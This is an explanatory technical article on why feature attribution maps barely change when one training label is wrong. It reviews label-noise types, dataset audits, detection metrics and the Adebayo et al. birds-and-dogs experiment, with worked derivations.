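# Why mislabelled training examples are hard to find with feature attribution methods

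## Wrong labels in training data and the tools for finding them

A mislabelled example is a training example whose recorded label differs from the correct one. Such examples are common in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled inputs, because annotators make mistakes, categories overlap, and automatic labelling copies the errors of its source. Label cleaning means finding these examples and correcting or removing them. Developers often use feature attribution methods to help with this. These methods score each part of an input by its contribution to one output of a trained model. For an image, the scores form a heat map called an attribution map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether such maps help to diagnose several kinds of fault in a model, and found that they did not conclusively identify mislabelled training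 examples.

Their test used a classifier that tells birds from dogs, with the labels of 10% of the training images flipped. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "bird". The photograph and the label each look normal alone, and only the pairing is wrong. A person who saw them together would notice the error immediately, but nobody checks every pair in a large dataset.

### How a classifier learns from labels

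A classifier takes an input x, here the pixel values of a photograph, and combines it with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The result is one raw score for each class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The recorded label is used only after this calculation, in the training loss, which is high when the model gives that label a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded class. Suppose the model gives the dog photograph a logit of 2 for "dog" and −1 for "bird", so the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is 3.05 with the recorded label "bird" and would be 0.05 with the label "dog".

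Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training set. That average is computed with the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, so the mislabelled photograph shifts the parameters towards predicting "bird". The loss depends directly on the recorded label, while a logit depends on it only through the label's effect on the parameters during training.

### Kinds of label noise

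Label noise means both wrong labels and the process that produces them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the process by P(ỹ | x, y), the probability that an example with input x and correct label y is recorded with label ỹ. In the two kinds of label noise that researchers simulate most, this probability depends only on the correct label. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) defines both kinds, using ε for the probability that a label flips and C for the set of classes.

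Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, a flipped label is equally likely to land on any wrong class:

P(ỹ = j | y = i) = ε / (|C| − 1) for every j ≠ i, and P(ỹ = i | y = i) = 1 − ε

With ten classes and ε = 0.09, each of the nine wrong classes receives 1% of the examples. Under class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise, the label still survives with probability 1 − ε, but one wrong class j is likelier than the rest:

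P(ỹ = j | y = i) > P(ỹ = c | y = i) for every other wrong class c

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". The birds and dogs example has only two classes, so each image has only one possible wrong label, and the noise can depend on the class only if dogs and birds are mislabelled at different rates.

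The remaining kind of label noise depends on the input, so P(ỹ | x, y) varies between examples of the same class. For example, an annotator who works quickly might label dogs as "bird" mainly when the photograph shows a lot of sky.

For finding errors, a coarser division into isolated and systematic errors matters more. An isolated label error is a wrong label that no feature of the input predicts, such as a random slip by an annotator. A systematic label error is one of many that share a cause, and it can be predicted from the class or some feature of the input. Uniform noise produces isolated errors, while noise that depends on the class or the input produces systematic ones. A model can learn a systematic error as it learns any other regularity, but it can fit an isolated error only by memorisation, which means fitting that example's label without support from other examples.

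### How common wrong labels are

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports the largest recent audit that includes training data. RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark for document classification, with 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, drawn from litigation against US tobacco companies. Seven annotators reviewed every page over about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the training split, 8.97% were wrong, or 10.45% including pages that fit two categories. For about half of the errors, no category in the dataset was correct, so the only fix was to remove the page.

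These errors are systematic. The error rate ranges from about 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and 83.9% of the relabelled letters turned out to be memos. The dataset came without written definitions of its categories, so labellers had to decide for themselves how to tell letters from memos. An even clearer example is the placeholder text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which appears on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test split, including the 11 with another label.

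Other training sets have even higher error rates. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates for several that researchers use to study label noise. CIFAR-10N adds new human labels to the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and 9.0%, 17.2% or 40.2% of these labels are wrong, depending on which of the annotators' answers count as the label. Food-101N labels each image with the search query that returned it, and people who checked 52,867 training images found that 18.4% of the labels were wrong.

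Estimates of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, depend heavily on what counts as an error. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues examined the test sets of ten benchmarks and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers then checked them and found that 51% on average were wrong. For ImageNet, the researchers used the validation set because the test labels are not public. They checked 5,440 of its 50,000 images and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83%. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag.

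For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects from several ImageNet classes, so the choice of a single label is often arbitrary. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) finds 11.1% of labels incorrect using the same annotations without the unsure cases, and 15.7% using an older relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports 8.09% for a subset of 30,908 records. All of these figures are for validation images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set.

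Anyone cleaning a dataset should therefore expect anywhere from under 1% to 40% of its labels to be wrong, and should decide what counts as wrong before measuring how well a tool finds those labels.

### Three families of tools

Feature attribution methods start from a trained model, one input and one output, usually the logit of a class. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the logit. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, where F is the output. LIME and SHAP instead approximate the model near the input with a simple function and read the scores from that function. SHAP's scores approximate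 Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors by a rule from game theory. Modified back-propagation methods, such as Guided Back-propagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output backwards through the network as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but with altered rules at each layer. All of these scores divide one output among the parts of one input. To find wrong labels with them, a person has to look for something odd in each map of scores or reduce each map to a single number.

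Loss-based ranking sorts the training examples by how far the model's predictions are from the recorded labels, with the largest mismatch first. The measure may be the cross-entropy loss or the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the recorded class. Area Under the Margin, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes it, averages such a margin over training, because a model trained for long enough also memorises wrong labels. Confident learning, the algorithm behind the 2021 audit of test sets, uses predictions from models that were not trained on the examples being checked. The dog photograph from above, with its loss of 3.05, would rank near the top of any of these lists unless the model had already memorised it.

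Influence-based ranking instead uses the change in a chosen model behaviour if one training example were absent. This can be measured directly by deleting the example, retraining and comparing the two models. Doing so for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, which is impractical for most models, so methods such as TracIn estimate the effect from gradients in a single training run. An example's influence on its own loss, called its self-influence, tends to be high when its label is wrong, because the rest of the data offers little support for that label. As with ranking by loss, the highest-ranked examples are treated as suspected label errors.

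### How to judge a detector

A full review like the one of RVL-CDIP is rare, because few teams have seven annotators and two years. In practice, a person inspects part of the data and uses a method to choose which part. The method ranks the examples by score, and the person works down the list until time runs out.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 examples in a training set have wrong labels, and a person has time to inspect 1,000 examples. Inspecting in random order, the person finds about 100 errors and leaves 900. If 80% of the first 1,000 examples in a ranking are mislabelled (a precision of 80%), the person finds 800 errors and leaves 200. After correction, the error rate is 2% with the ranking and about 9% with random order, down from 10%. Recall, the share of all wrong labels found, is also 80% with the ranking because the number of inspections equals the number of errors. Pickler and colleagues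 compare methods under this condition and report the share of wrong labels missed, which would be 20% here.

Precision and recall describe the list at one stopping point, while two other measures summarise the whole list. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. A random order gives 0.5. The AUPRC, or area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average of the precision values at each wrong label in the list. For a random order, it equals the share of wrong labels in the data, here 0.1. The table compares the random order with two rankings. In ranking A, 800 wrong labels are in the first 1,000 places and the other 200 are scattered over the remaining 9,000. In ranking B, all 1,000 are scattered over the first 2,000 places.

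| Order of inspection | Wrong labels in the first 1,000 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ranking A | 800 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Ranking B | 500 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Ranking B has the better AUROC because it places no wrong label near the bottom of its list, but a person with time for 1,000 inspections finds 300 fewer errors with it. When wrong labels are a small minority, AUPRC better reflects how many errors an inspector will find. However, a method can have a good AUPRC and still use a poor threshold for flagging labels. In experiments from *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning often matched a rival method on AUPRC, but its own threshold flagged too few examples. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it caught only 42.3% of the mislabelled images.

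The inspection budget also limits how many wrong labels any ranking can find. Guo ranked the ImageNet validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Of the lowest-ranked 3.8%, 58% had wrong labels, five times the overall rate of 11.1%. Precision equals the overall error rate times recall, divided by the share of the data inspected, so the 3.8% contained about a fifth of all the wrong labels. A perfect ranking would have placed about a third of them there.

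To calculate any of these measures, a researcher must already know which labels are wrong. They can either have people carefully relabel the data or deliberately flip labels in a dataset they assume is clean. Flipping takes much less work, but Myrtakis and colleagues note that tests of influence-based methods often use uniform noise, which produces isolated errors. A method that finds these errors well may still fail on a dataset like RVL-CDIP, where a model trained on the labels learns to classify some memos as letters.

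## Why an attribution hardly changes when one label is wrong

A score can rank wrong labels above right ones only if it depends on the recorded label. Unlike the training loss, most feature attributions depend on it only through the model's parameters, and one label among thousands has little effect on those. The full argument has four steps:

1. An attribution is a function of the input, the model's parameters and the output that someone has chosen to explain.
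2. The recorded label is none of these, so it can affect the attribution only through the parameters.
3. One label among many usually moves the parameters very little.
4. The attribution is therefore nearly the same whether the label is right or wrong.

That one wrong label hardly changes an attribution is a derived result, not an experimental one. Exceptions arise when the attribution calculation uses the label directly or when one example has an unusually strong effect on the model.

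In their debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of an input x, a model F and one of its outputs F_k(x). Some methods need slightly more than these. For example, Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages over many baselines from the training set, but it uses only the training inputs, not their labels.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, proposes implementation invariance, the rule that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should have identical attributions, however they work inside. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients follow this rule. If training with the right label and training with the wrong one led to the same function, each method would give both networks identical attribution maps. LRP breaks the rule, so its maps could differ between two such networks,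 but only because of internal details that don't affect any prediction.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. It computes one logit, z = w·x, and converts it into the probability of class 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With illustrative weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (1, 1), the logit is 1 and p is 0.731.

Input-times-gradient attribution multiplies each part of the input by the gradient of the logit with respect to that part. The gradient of w·x is w, so the attribution is (1 × 2, 1 × −1) = (2, −1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores, because the gradient is constant along the path. Neither method uses the recorded label. The loss does depend on the label, and is −log 0.731 = 0.31 if the label is 1 and −log 0.269 = 1.31 if it is 0.

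So far the weights are fixed, but a wrong label also affects training. Suppose the weights (2, −1) come from training on 1,000 examples, with label 1 on this one, and someone flips that label to 0 and retrains. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)x, where y is the recorded label. Changing y from 1 to 0 adds x to this gradient, and therefore adds x/1,000 = (0.001, 0.001) to the gradient of the average loss. The weights that minimise the average loss then move by approximately

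Δw ≈ −H⁻¹ x / n

where n is the number of examples and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. If H⁻¹ is 5 times the identity matrix, the weights move by (−0.005, −0.005). The attribution changes from (2, −1) to about (1.995, −1.005), while the loss on this example rises from 0.31 to 1.31.

The values of n and H are also illustrative, but the division by n holds generally. Many wrong labels can move the weights much further, but all examples share the weights, so the map changes for correctly labelled examples too. In logistic regression, the gradient map is w for all 1,000 examples, so it cannot separate the mislabelled ones from the rest.

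### What the sign of a score adds

A network with two classes often has a single sigmoid output. If p is the probability of "bird", then the probability of "dog" is 1 − p, and their gradients with respect to the input are

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z and ∇(1 − p) = −p(1 − p)∇z

The gradients for "bird" and "dog" differ only in sign. Plain gradient maps often show absolute values, which makes the maps for the two classes identical. Such a map can show which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not which class the evidence favours. The network in the birds-and-dogs experiment had a sigmoid final layer, and its basic gradient map used absolute values. Two of the other methods tested also lose the sign, because one squares the scores and the other takes their variance over noisy copies of the image.

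The sign of an attribution score matters for checking labels. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), a feature gets a negative score when it is evidence for a class other than the one being explained, and features with large negative scores are often highly relevant to the task. In a photograph of a dog labelled "bird", the features with negative scores are the ones that conflict with the label.

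Keeping the sign of the scores is of limited help. In the worked example, the log-odds of class 0 are −z, so the map for class 0 is (−2, 1). Its scores add up to −1, which means that the model favours class 1, but this sum is just the model's output for class 0, which anyone can read without computing a map. Integrated Gradients scores similarly add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This total is hard to see in a picture, particularly after the usual rescaling of each map to a fixed range.

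### Attributions that use the recorded label

The label can directly affect an attribution either by selecting which output to explain or by entering the loss, if the attribution explains the loss instead of an output.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) writes an attribution as e(x, f(·; θ), y), where θ stands for the parameters and y is the class to explain. This definition doesn't specify how to choose y. The recorded label has no direct effect on the attribution if y is the class the model predicts, but if y is the recorded class, changing the label changes which logit the attribution explains. With many classes, the attributions for the two labels can differ in shape as well as sign, because each logit has its own gradient.

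This invalidates the second step of the argument, but it helps only a little. A map for "bird" on a photograph of a dog shows which pixels raise or lower the "bird" logit. Anyone could request the same map if the photograph were labelled correctly. To judge whether "bird" is the wrong label, a person would have to see that the evidence for "bird" is weaker than the evidence for "dog", which the two logits already show.

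Attributing the loss makes the role of the label explicit. For logistic regression the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss with respect to z is −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y. The gradient of z with respect to the input is w. By the chain rule,

∇ₓℓ = (p − y)w

The factor p − y is the residual, the difference between the predicted probability and the recorded label. In the worked example it is −0.269 for label 1 and 0.731 for label 0, so the gradient of the loss is (−0.54, 0.27) or (1.46, −0.73), respectively. Both gradients are multiples of w, and the label determines only the multiple.

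With several classes, let y_k be 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The same steps give

∇ₓℓ = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇ₓz_k

The logit gradients ∇ₓz_k don't depend on the label. The gradient of the loss is their sum, with each class's gradient weighted by its residual, so the label affects only the weights. If the model confidently agrees with the label, every residual is close to zero and the map is almost blank. If it confidently predicts "dog" and the label is "bird", the map is close to the gradient of the "dog" logit minus the gradient of the "bird" logit. The size of the map is then informative, but rescaling each map for display removes that information.

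The table applies input-times-gradient to the worked example, with the weights held at (2, −1).

| What the map explains | Scores if the label is 1 | Scores if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Log-odds of the recorded class | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Log-odds of the recorded class, absolute values | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Training loss | (−0.54, 0.27) | (1.46, −0.73) |

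Another reason to distinguish gradients of logits from gradients of the loss is that a strange logit map may have nothing to do with the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Each logit's gradient changes by ∇g, which can be anything. The gradient of the loss stays the same, because the residuals in the formula above add up to zero and ∇g cancels out. Two models can therefore have the same predictions and loss on every example but completely different logit maps.

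### When one label does move the model

One label can move the parameters substantially when the model memorises the example. Suppose the example above has a third input equal to 1, and this input is 0 in the other 999 examples, so no other label affects its weight. Assume training includes a mild penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.0001, and hold the first two weights at 2 and −1. The third weight v then satisfies v = (y − p)/(nλ) = 10(y − p), which gives v ≈ 1.10 if the label is 1 and v ≈ −2.24 if it is 0.

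The attribution is now (2, −1, 1.10) with the correct label and (2, −1, −2.24) with the wrong one, so flipping the label changes it a great deal. The model also fits the wrong label, as the probability of class 1 falls to 0.22 and the loss for label 0 falls from 1.31 to 0.25. A deep network can build a feature like this internally, for example from a combination of pixels that occurs in only one photograph.

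Even in this case, a developer cannot find the error from the map. The developer normally has one model, trained on the recorded labels, and one map for the example. The scores (2, −1, −2.24) would be the same if the example belonged to class 0 and was merely unusual. To see that the label caused the third score, the developer would have to correct the label and retrain, which requires already suspecting it.

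The formula for Δw also assumes that training always ends at the same minimum. This is true of logistic regression with a penalty, but deep networks start from random parameters and are trained on the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. *MAGIC* (2025), which introduces a method for predicting how a model would change if some training data were deleted, describes this randomness as a conceptual obstacle to tracing predictions back to the data. It fixes the randomness and studies a single model, whose behaviour is then fully determined by the training data. If the randomness is not fixed, a difference between the maps of two separately trained networks could come from the changed label or from the random seed, so comparing them may overstate the effect of the label.

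The last step of the argument depends on small changes in the parameters producing small changes in the map. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) provides theoretical guarantees of robustness to changes in the input and the model for methods such as SHAP, which remove parts of the input and measure the change in the output. Plain gradients can be less stable. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient depends on which units are active, so it can jump when a tiny change in the parameters switches a unit on or off. Such a jump doesn't indicate a wrong label, because a small change in any other training example can also cause it.

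### Randomising every label

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how attributions respond when all the training labels are random. They shuffled the training labels of MNIST and of Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, and trained networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the networks had to memorise them, and their test accuracy was no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

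The plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, became more disconnected. The Guided Back-propagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clear. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

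Part of the explanation is that background pixels in MNIST are zero, so the product of input and gradient is zero there whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out. In a separate analysis, the researchers worked out the gradient of a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at each pixel depends on which units around it are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. The resulting maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no training data.

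A bad result in this test counts against using a method to find wrong labels. If a map still looks plausible after all the labels have been shuffled, a person looking at it could not notice the effect of one wrong label. A good result is much weaker evidence in the method's favour. With ten classes of similar size, shuffling changes about nine labels in ten, which is tens of thousands of labels in MNIST. A method's maps can change after that and still not change visibly when one label is flipped. In the logistic example, shuffling every label would push the weights towards zero and change the gradient map completely, but flipping one label moves each weight by only 0.005. The researchers also used test images, so their results do not show how maps change on the training images that the networks had memorised, where one label can have the most effect.

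The 2018 paper also includes a better-known test that replaces the trained parameters with random ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of that test depends on the task. Plain gradients and Guided Back-propagation both pass when the images contain several objects and only one of them determines the label. This criticism concerns random parameters, so it does not undermine the results with shuffled labels.

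More recent evidence suggests that some attribution maps depend only weakly on what a model has learned from its labels, even when the change affects thousands of examples. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 images of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In another it appeared on half of each class, and in a third it was absent. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images with the same link between watermark and class, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

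The researchers then measured the average attribution score inside the watermarked area relative to the whole image, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the watermark's link to the class during training explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images.

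This result is limited because the researchers took the absolute value of each score, so they could not have detected a change of sign, and because they left out plain gradients, which changed clearly in the 2018 test. Even so, a person looking at these maps would have had trouble telling a network that had learned a false rule from one that had not.

### High scores for features unrelated to the class

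An attribution map can also look wrong when every label is right. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that popular attribution methods cannot reliably be used to answer questions about training data, because they give high scores to features that have no relation to the class. Their counter-examples use suppressor variables, which carry no information about the class by themselves but which a model can use to remove noise from a feature that does.

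In the simplest example, the first feature is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and the second feature, X₂, is independent of Y. The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1 and recovers Y exactly. X₂ therefore has the same weight as X₁, even though it cannot predict Y on its own and cancels out of the model's output.

The weights (2, −1) in the logistic example could have a similar origin. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a signal s and an unrelated disturbance d that produce the features x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If the second feature is 2d instead, then 2x₁ − x₂ = 2s, and the model with weights (2, −1) responds only to the signal. A person would probably take the score of −1 for x₂ as evidence against class 1, but x₂ has no connection with the class. In a dataset with independent features, the same weight would be real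 evidence against class 1. The weights and attributions are identical in the two cases, so we can tell them apart only if we know how the features are related.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods behave in a more general version of the problem. The first feature is the class, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise. The second feature is noise only. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has weights in the proportion

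w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

so the second feature has a non-zero weight whenever the noise terms are correlated. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, and the useless feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. The researchers note that the ratio can exceed two in other settings, so keeping only the highest scores does not solve the problem. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the second feature a non-zero score.

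Haufe and colleagues call the missing condition the "statistical association property". A method has this property if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates a statistical association between that feature and the target. Using attributions to check data quality assumes this property. Suppose a map of a dog photograph has high scores on the sky. Annotators may have tended to label photographs with a lot of sky as "bird". Or the labels could be fine and the network could be using the sky to correct for the lighting, which Haufe and colleagues list among the possible suppressors in images. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust its reading of blood pressure. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the data were faulty.

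A common check on attributions is to delete the features with high scores and measure whether the predictions get worse. This check does not detect the problem, because deleting a suppressor brings back the noise it removed. The predictions then get worse, so the high score looks justified.

The scores describe the model correctly, since it uses the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses, for instance to drop the others. But it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the data from the scores, and label cleaning requires such conclusions.

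How much suppressors matter in practice is less clear. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem and acknowledge that real suppressors are probably at least slightly correlated with the target. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a broader definition that allows a suppressor to be informative about the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the practical effect is hard to estimate and likely to differ between domains, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

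Some methods avoid the problem in the linear case by using the statistics of the training data. The Pattern method, for example, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor's score is then exactly zero. This removes one source of false alarms but does not make the scores sensitive to a single label. For a linear model, the method produces one set of scores for the whole dataset, so a mislabelled example gets the same scores as every other example.

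## The experiment that compared attributions under right and wrong labels

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested directly whether a wrong label changes an attribution map. They trained the birds-and-dogs classifier once with the right label for an image and once with the wrong one, then compared the two maps of that image. The maps looked similar for every method they tested, and they concluded that the methods "might be ineffective" for identifying mislabelled examples. The cautious wording fits the evidence, because they measured how similar the maps looked, not how many wrong labels someone could find with them.

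### The two networks

The researchers used 10,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of birds. They trained on 8,600 and split the rest evenly into a validation set and a test set. Their small network had five convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image, followed by three fully connected layers. They trained it for 40 passes through the data. With the correct labels, it classified 94% of the test images correctly.

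For the second network, the researchers flipped 860 of the training labels (10%) and kept the other settings the same. Test accuracy fell to 88%. They then compared the two networks' maps for the images with flipped labels.

If the first network's labels were all correct, the two training sets differed in 860 labels, including that of the image being compared. A difference between two maps could therefore come from the other 859 labels or from the randomness of training. A similarity is easier to interpret because it persisted despite these changes.

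The paper covers 15 attribution methods: seven based on gradients, six that modify back-propagation, and LIME and SHAP. The researchers mostly used common settings. SmoothGrad averaged over 50 noisy copies of each image, Integrated Gradients started from a black image, and LIME divided each image into 50 segments and fitted its simple function to 1,000 altered copies.

The maps always explained the class the network predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, so the recorded label could affect a map only through the network's parameters.

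### How similar the maps were

The researchers rescaled the maps to a common range and compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. SSIM compares two images in small windows. For a window with contents a and b, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)]

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_ab the covariance of the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ are small numbers that prevent division by zero. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The value for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

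SSIM between the maps for the right and wrong labels ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods. The paper doesn't break this range down by method.

Another test in the paper gives a separate reason to expect similar maps from several of the methods that modify back-propagation. The researchers replaced the weights of VGG-16, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from Guided Back-propagation, PatternNet and one version of LRP, among others, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output became random. Maps that depend so little on what those layers learned are unlikely to show the effect of one training label.

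### What a high SSIM can hide

Two maps can have a high SSIM and still differ in which pixels they mark as most important. The clearest evidence comes from the paper's test of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike a model's training data. The researchers computed maps for images from Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using a network trained on that set. They compared these with maps of the same images from networks trained on other data, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST.

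Besides SSIM, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when sorted by their scores in each map. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the results for five of the methods.

| Method | SSIM, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
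| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.0013 | 0.57 | −0.0023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.0017 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Guided Back-propagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 even though their pixel rankings were unrelated. One possible reason is the constant c₂ in the SSIM formula. Suppose two windows have the same mean and contain only faint, unrelated noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual value of c₂ on this scale is 0.0009, so the SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009) = 0.82. After rescaling, a map with a few very high scores contains many nearly flat windows like these, which raise the average SSIM.

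The main text reports only a range of SSIM values for the comparison of right and wrong labels. Without rank correlations, a reader can't tell whether the two networks' maps ranked the pixels similarly or merely looked alike.

The comparison also lacks a suitable baseline. For a different test, the paper reports an SSIM of about 0.000003 between its maps and random noise, which shows that unrelated images can score very low. But noise is a weak baseline for two maps of the same photograph, which are likely to share outlines and edges whatever the networks have learned. A better baseline, which the paper doesn't report, would be the SSIM between maps from two networks trained on correct labels but started from different random parameters. If that were also between 0.73 and 0.99, the wrong labels would have had no visible effect beyond that of retraining. If it were always close to 1, a value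 of 0.73 would suggest that wrong labels do change some maps.

The out-of-distribution results also suggest that 0.73 is not especially high, since gradient maps from networks trained on clothing and on digits reached 0.70. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.73 comes from photographs and 0.70 from small images with plain backgrounds.

### Explaining the loss instead of the prediction

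One of the four reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected that it explained the wrong quantity. The reviewer argued that one should explain the model's loss to find out why it misclassifies an example. The reviewer added that this also requires features that are meaningful on their own, which are easier to find in tabular data than in pixels.

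The researchers then repeated all the experiments with mislabelled examples, this time explaining the loss. For the methods that modify back-propagation, both SSIM and rank correlation were at least 0.85. For the other methods, SSIM was between 0.72 and 0.81 and rank correlation between 0.69 and 0.83. The rank correlations are more informative because they show that the maps of the loss largely agreed on which pixels mattered most, unlike the maps in the out-of-distribution test.

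This makes it less likely that the original similarity was an artifact of SSIM, but it does not rule out using the loss to find wrong labels. With two classes and fixed parameters, the label affects only the size and sign of the loss gradient, as in the logistic example. Taking absolute values removes the sign and rescaling removes the size, so two maps can match even if the original gradient was ten times larger with the wrong label. Testing whether the gradient's size could identify wrong labels would require the maps before rescaling.

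Another reviewer called the use of SSIM "ad-hoc" and said the paper offered little technical insight. The researchers replied that earlier studies had also used SSIM to measure visual similarity. In its overall assessment of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, the conference praised the experiments but asked for a more precise characterisation and more theory.

### How many wrong labels the network had learned

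A wrong label can change an attribution map most when the network has memorised that label, so it matters how many of the 860 flipped labels the second network had fitted. The paper gives only indirect evidence of this. It reports the network's training accuracy as 93.2% in the main text and 94.2% in the appendix, and doesn't specify whether accuracy was measured against the flipped labels or the original ones.

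If the 93.2% was measured against the flipped labels, the images with unchanged labels can account for at most 90 of those percentage points, because they make up 90% of the training set. The other 3.2 points, about 275 images, must come from flipped examples whose wrong labels the network had fitted. That is at least 32% of the flipped examples, or 42% with the appendix's figure.

If the accuracy was instead measured against the original labels, the network misclassified 6.8% of the training images. Even if all of these were flipped examples, the network fitted at most 68% of the wrong labels and still predicted the correct class for the other 32% of flipped examples.

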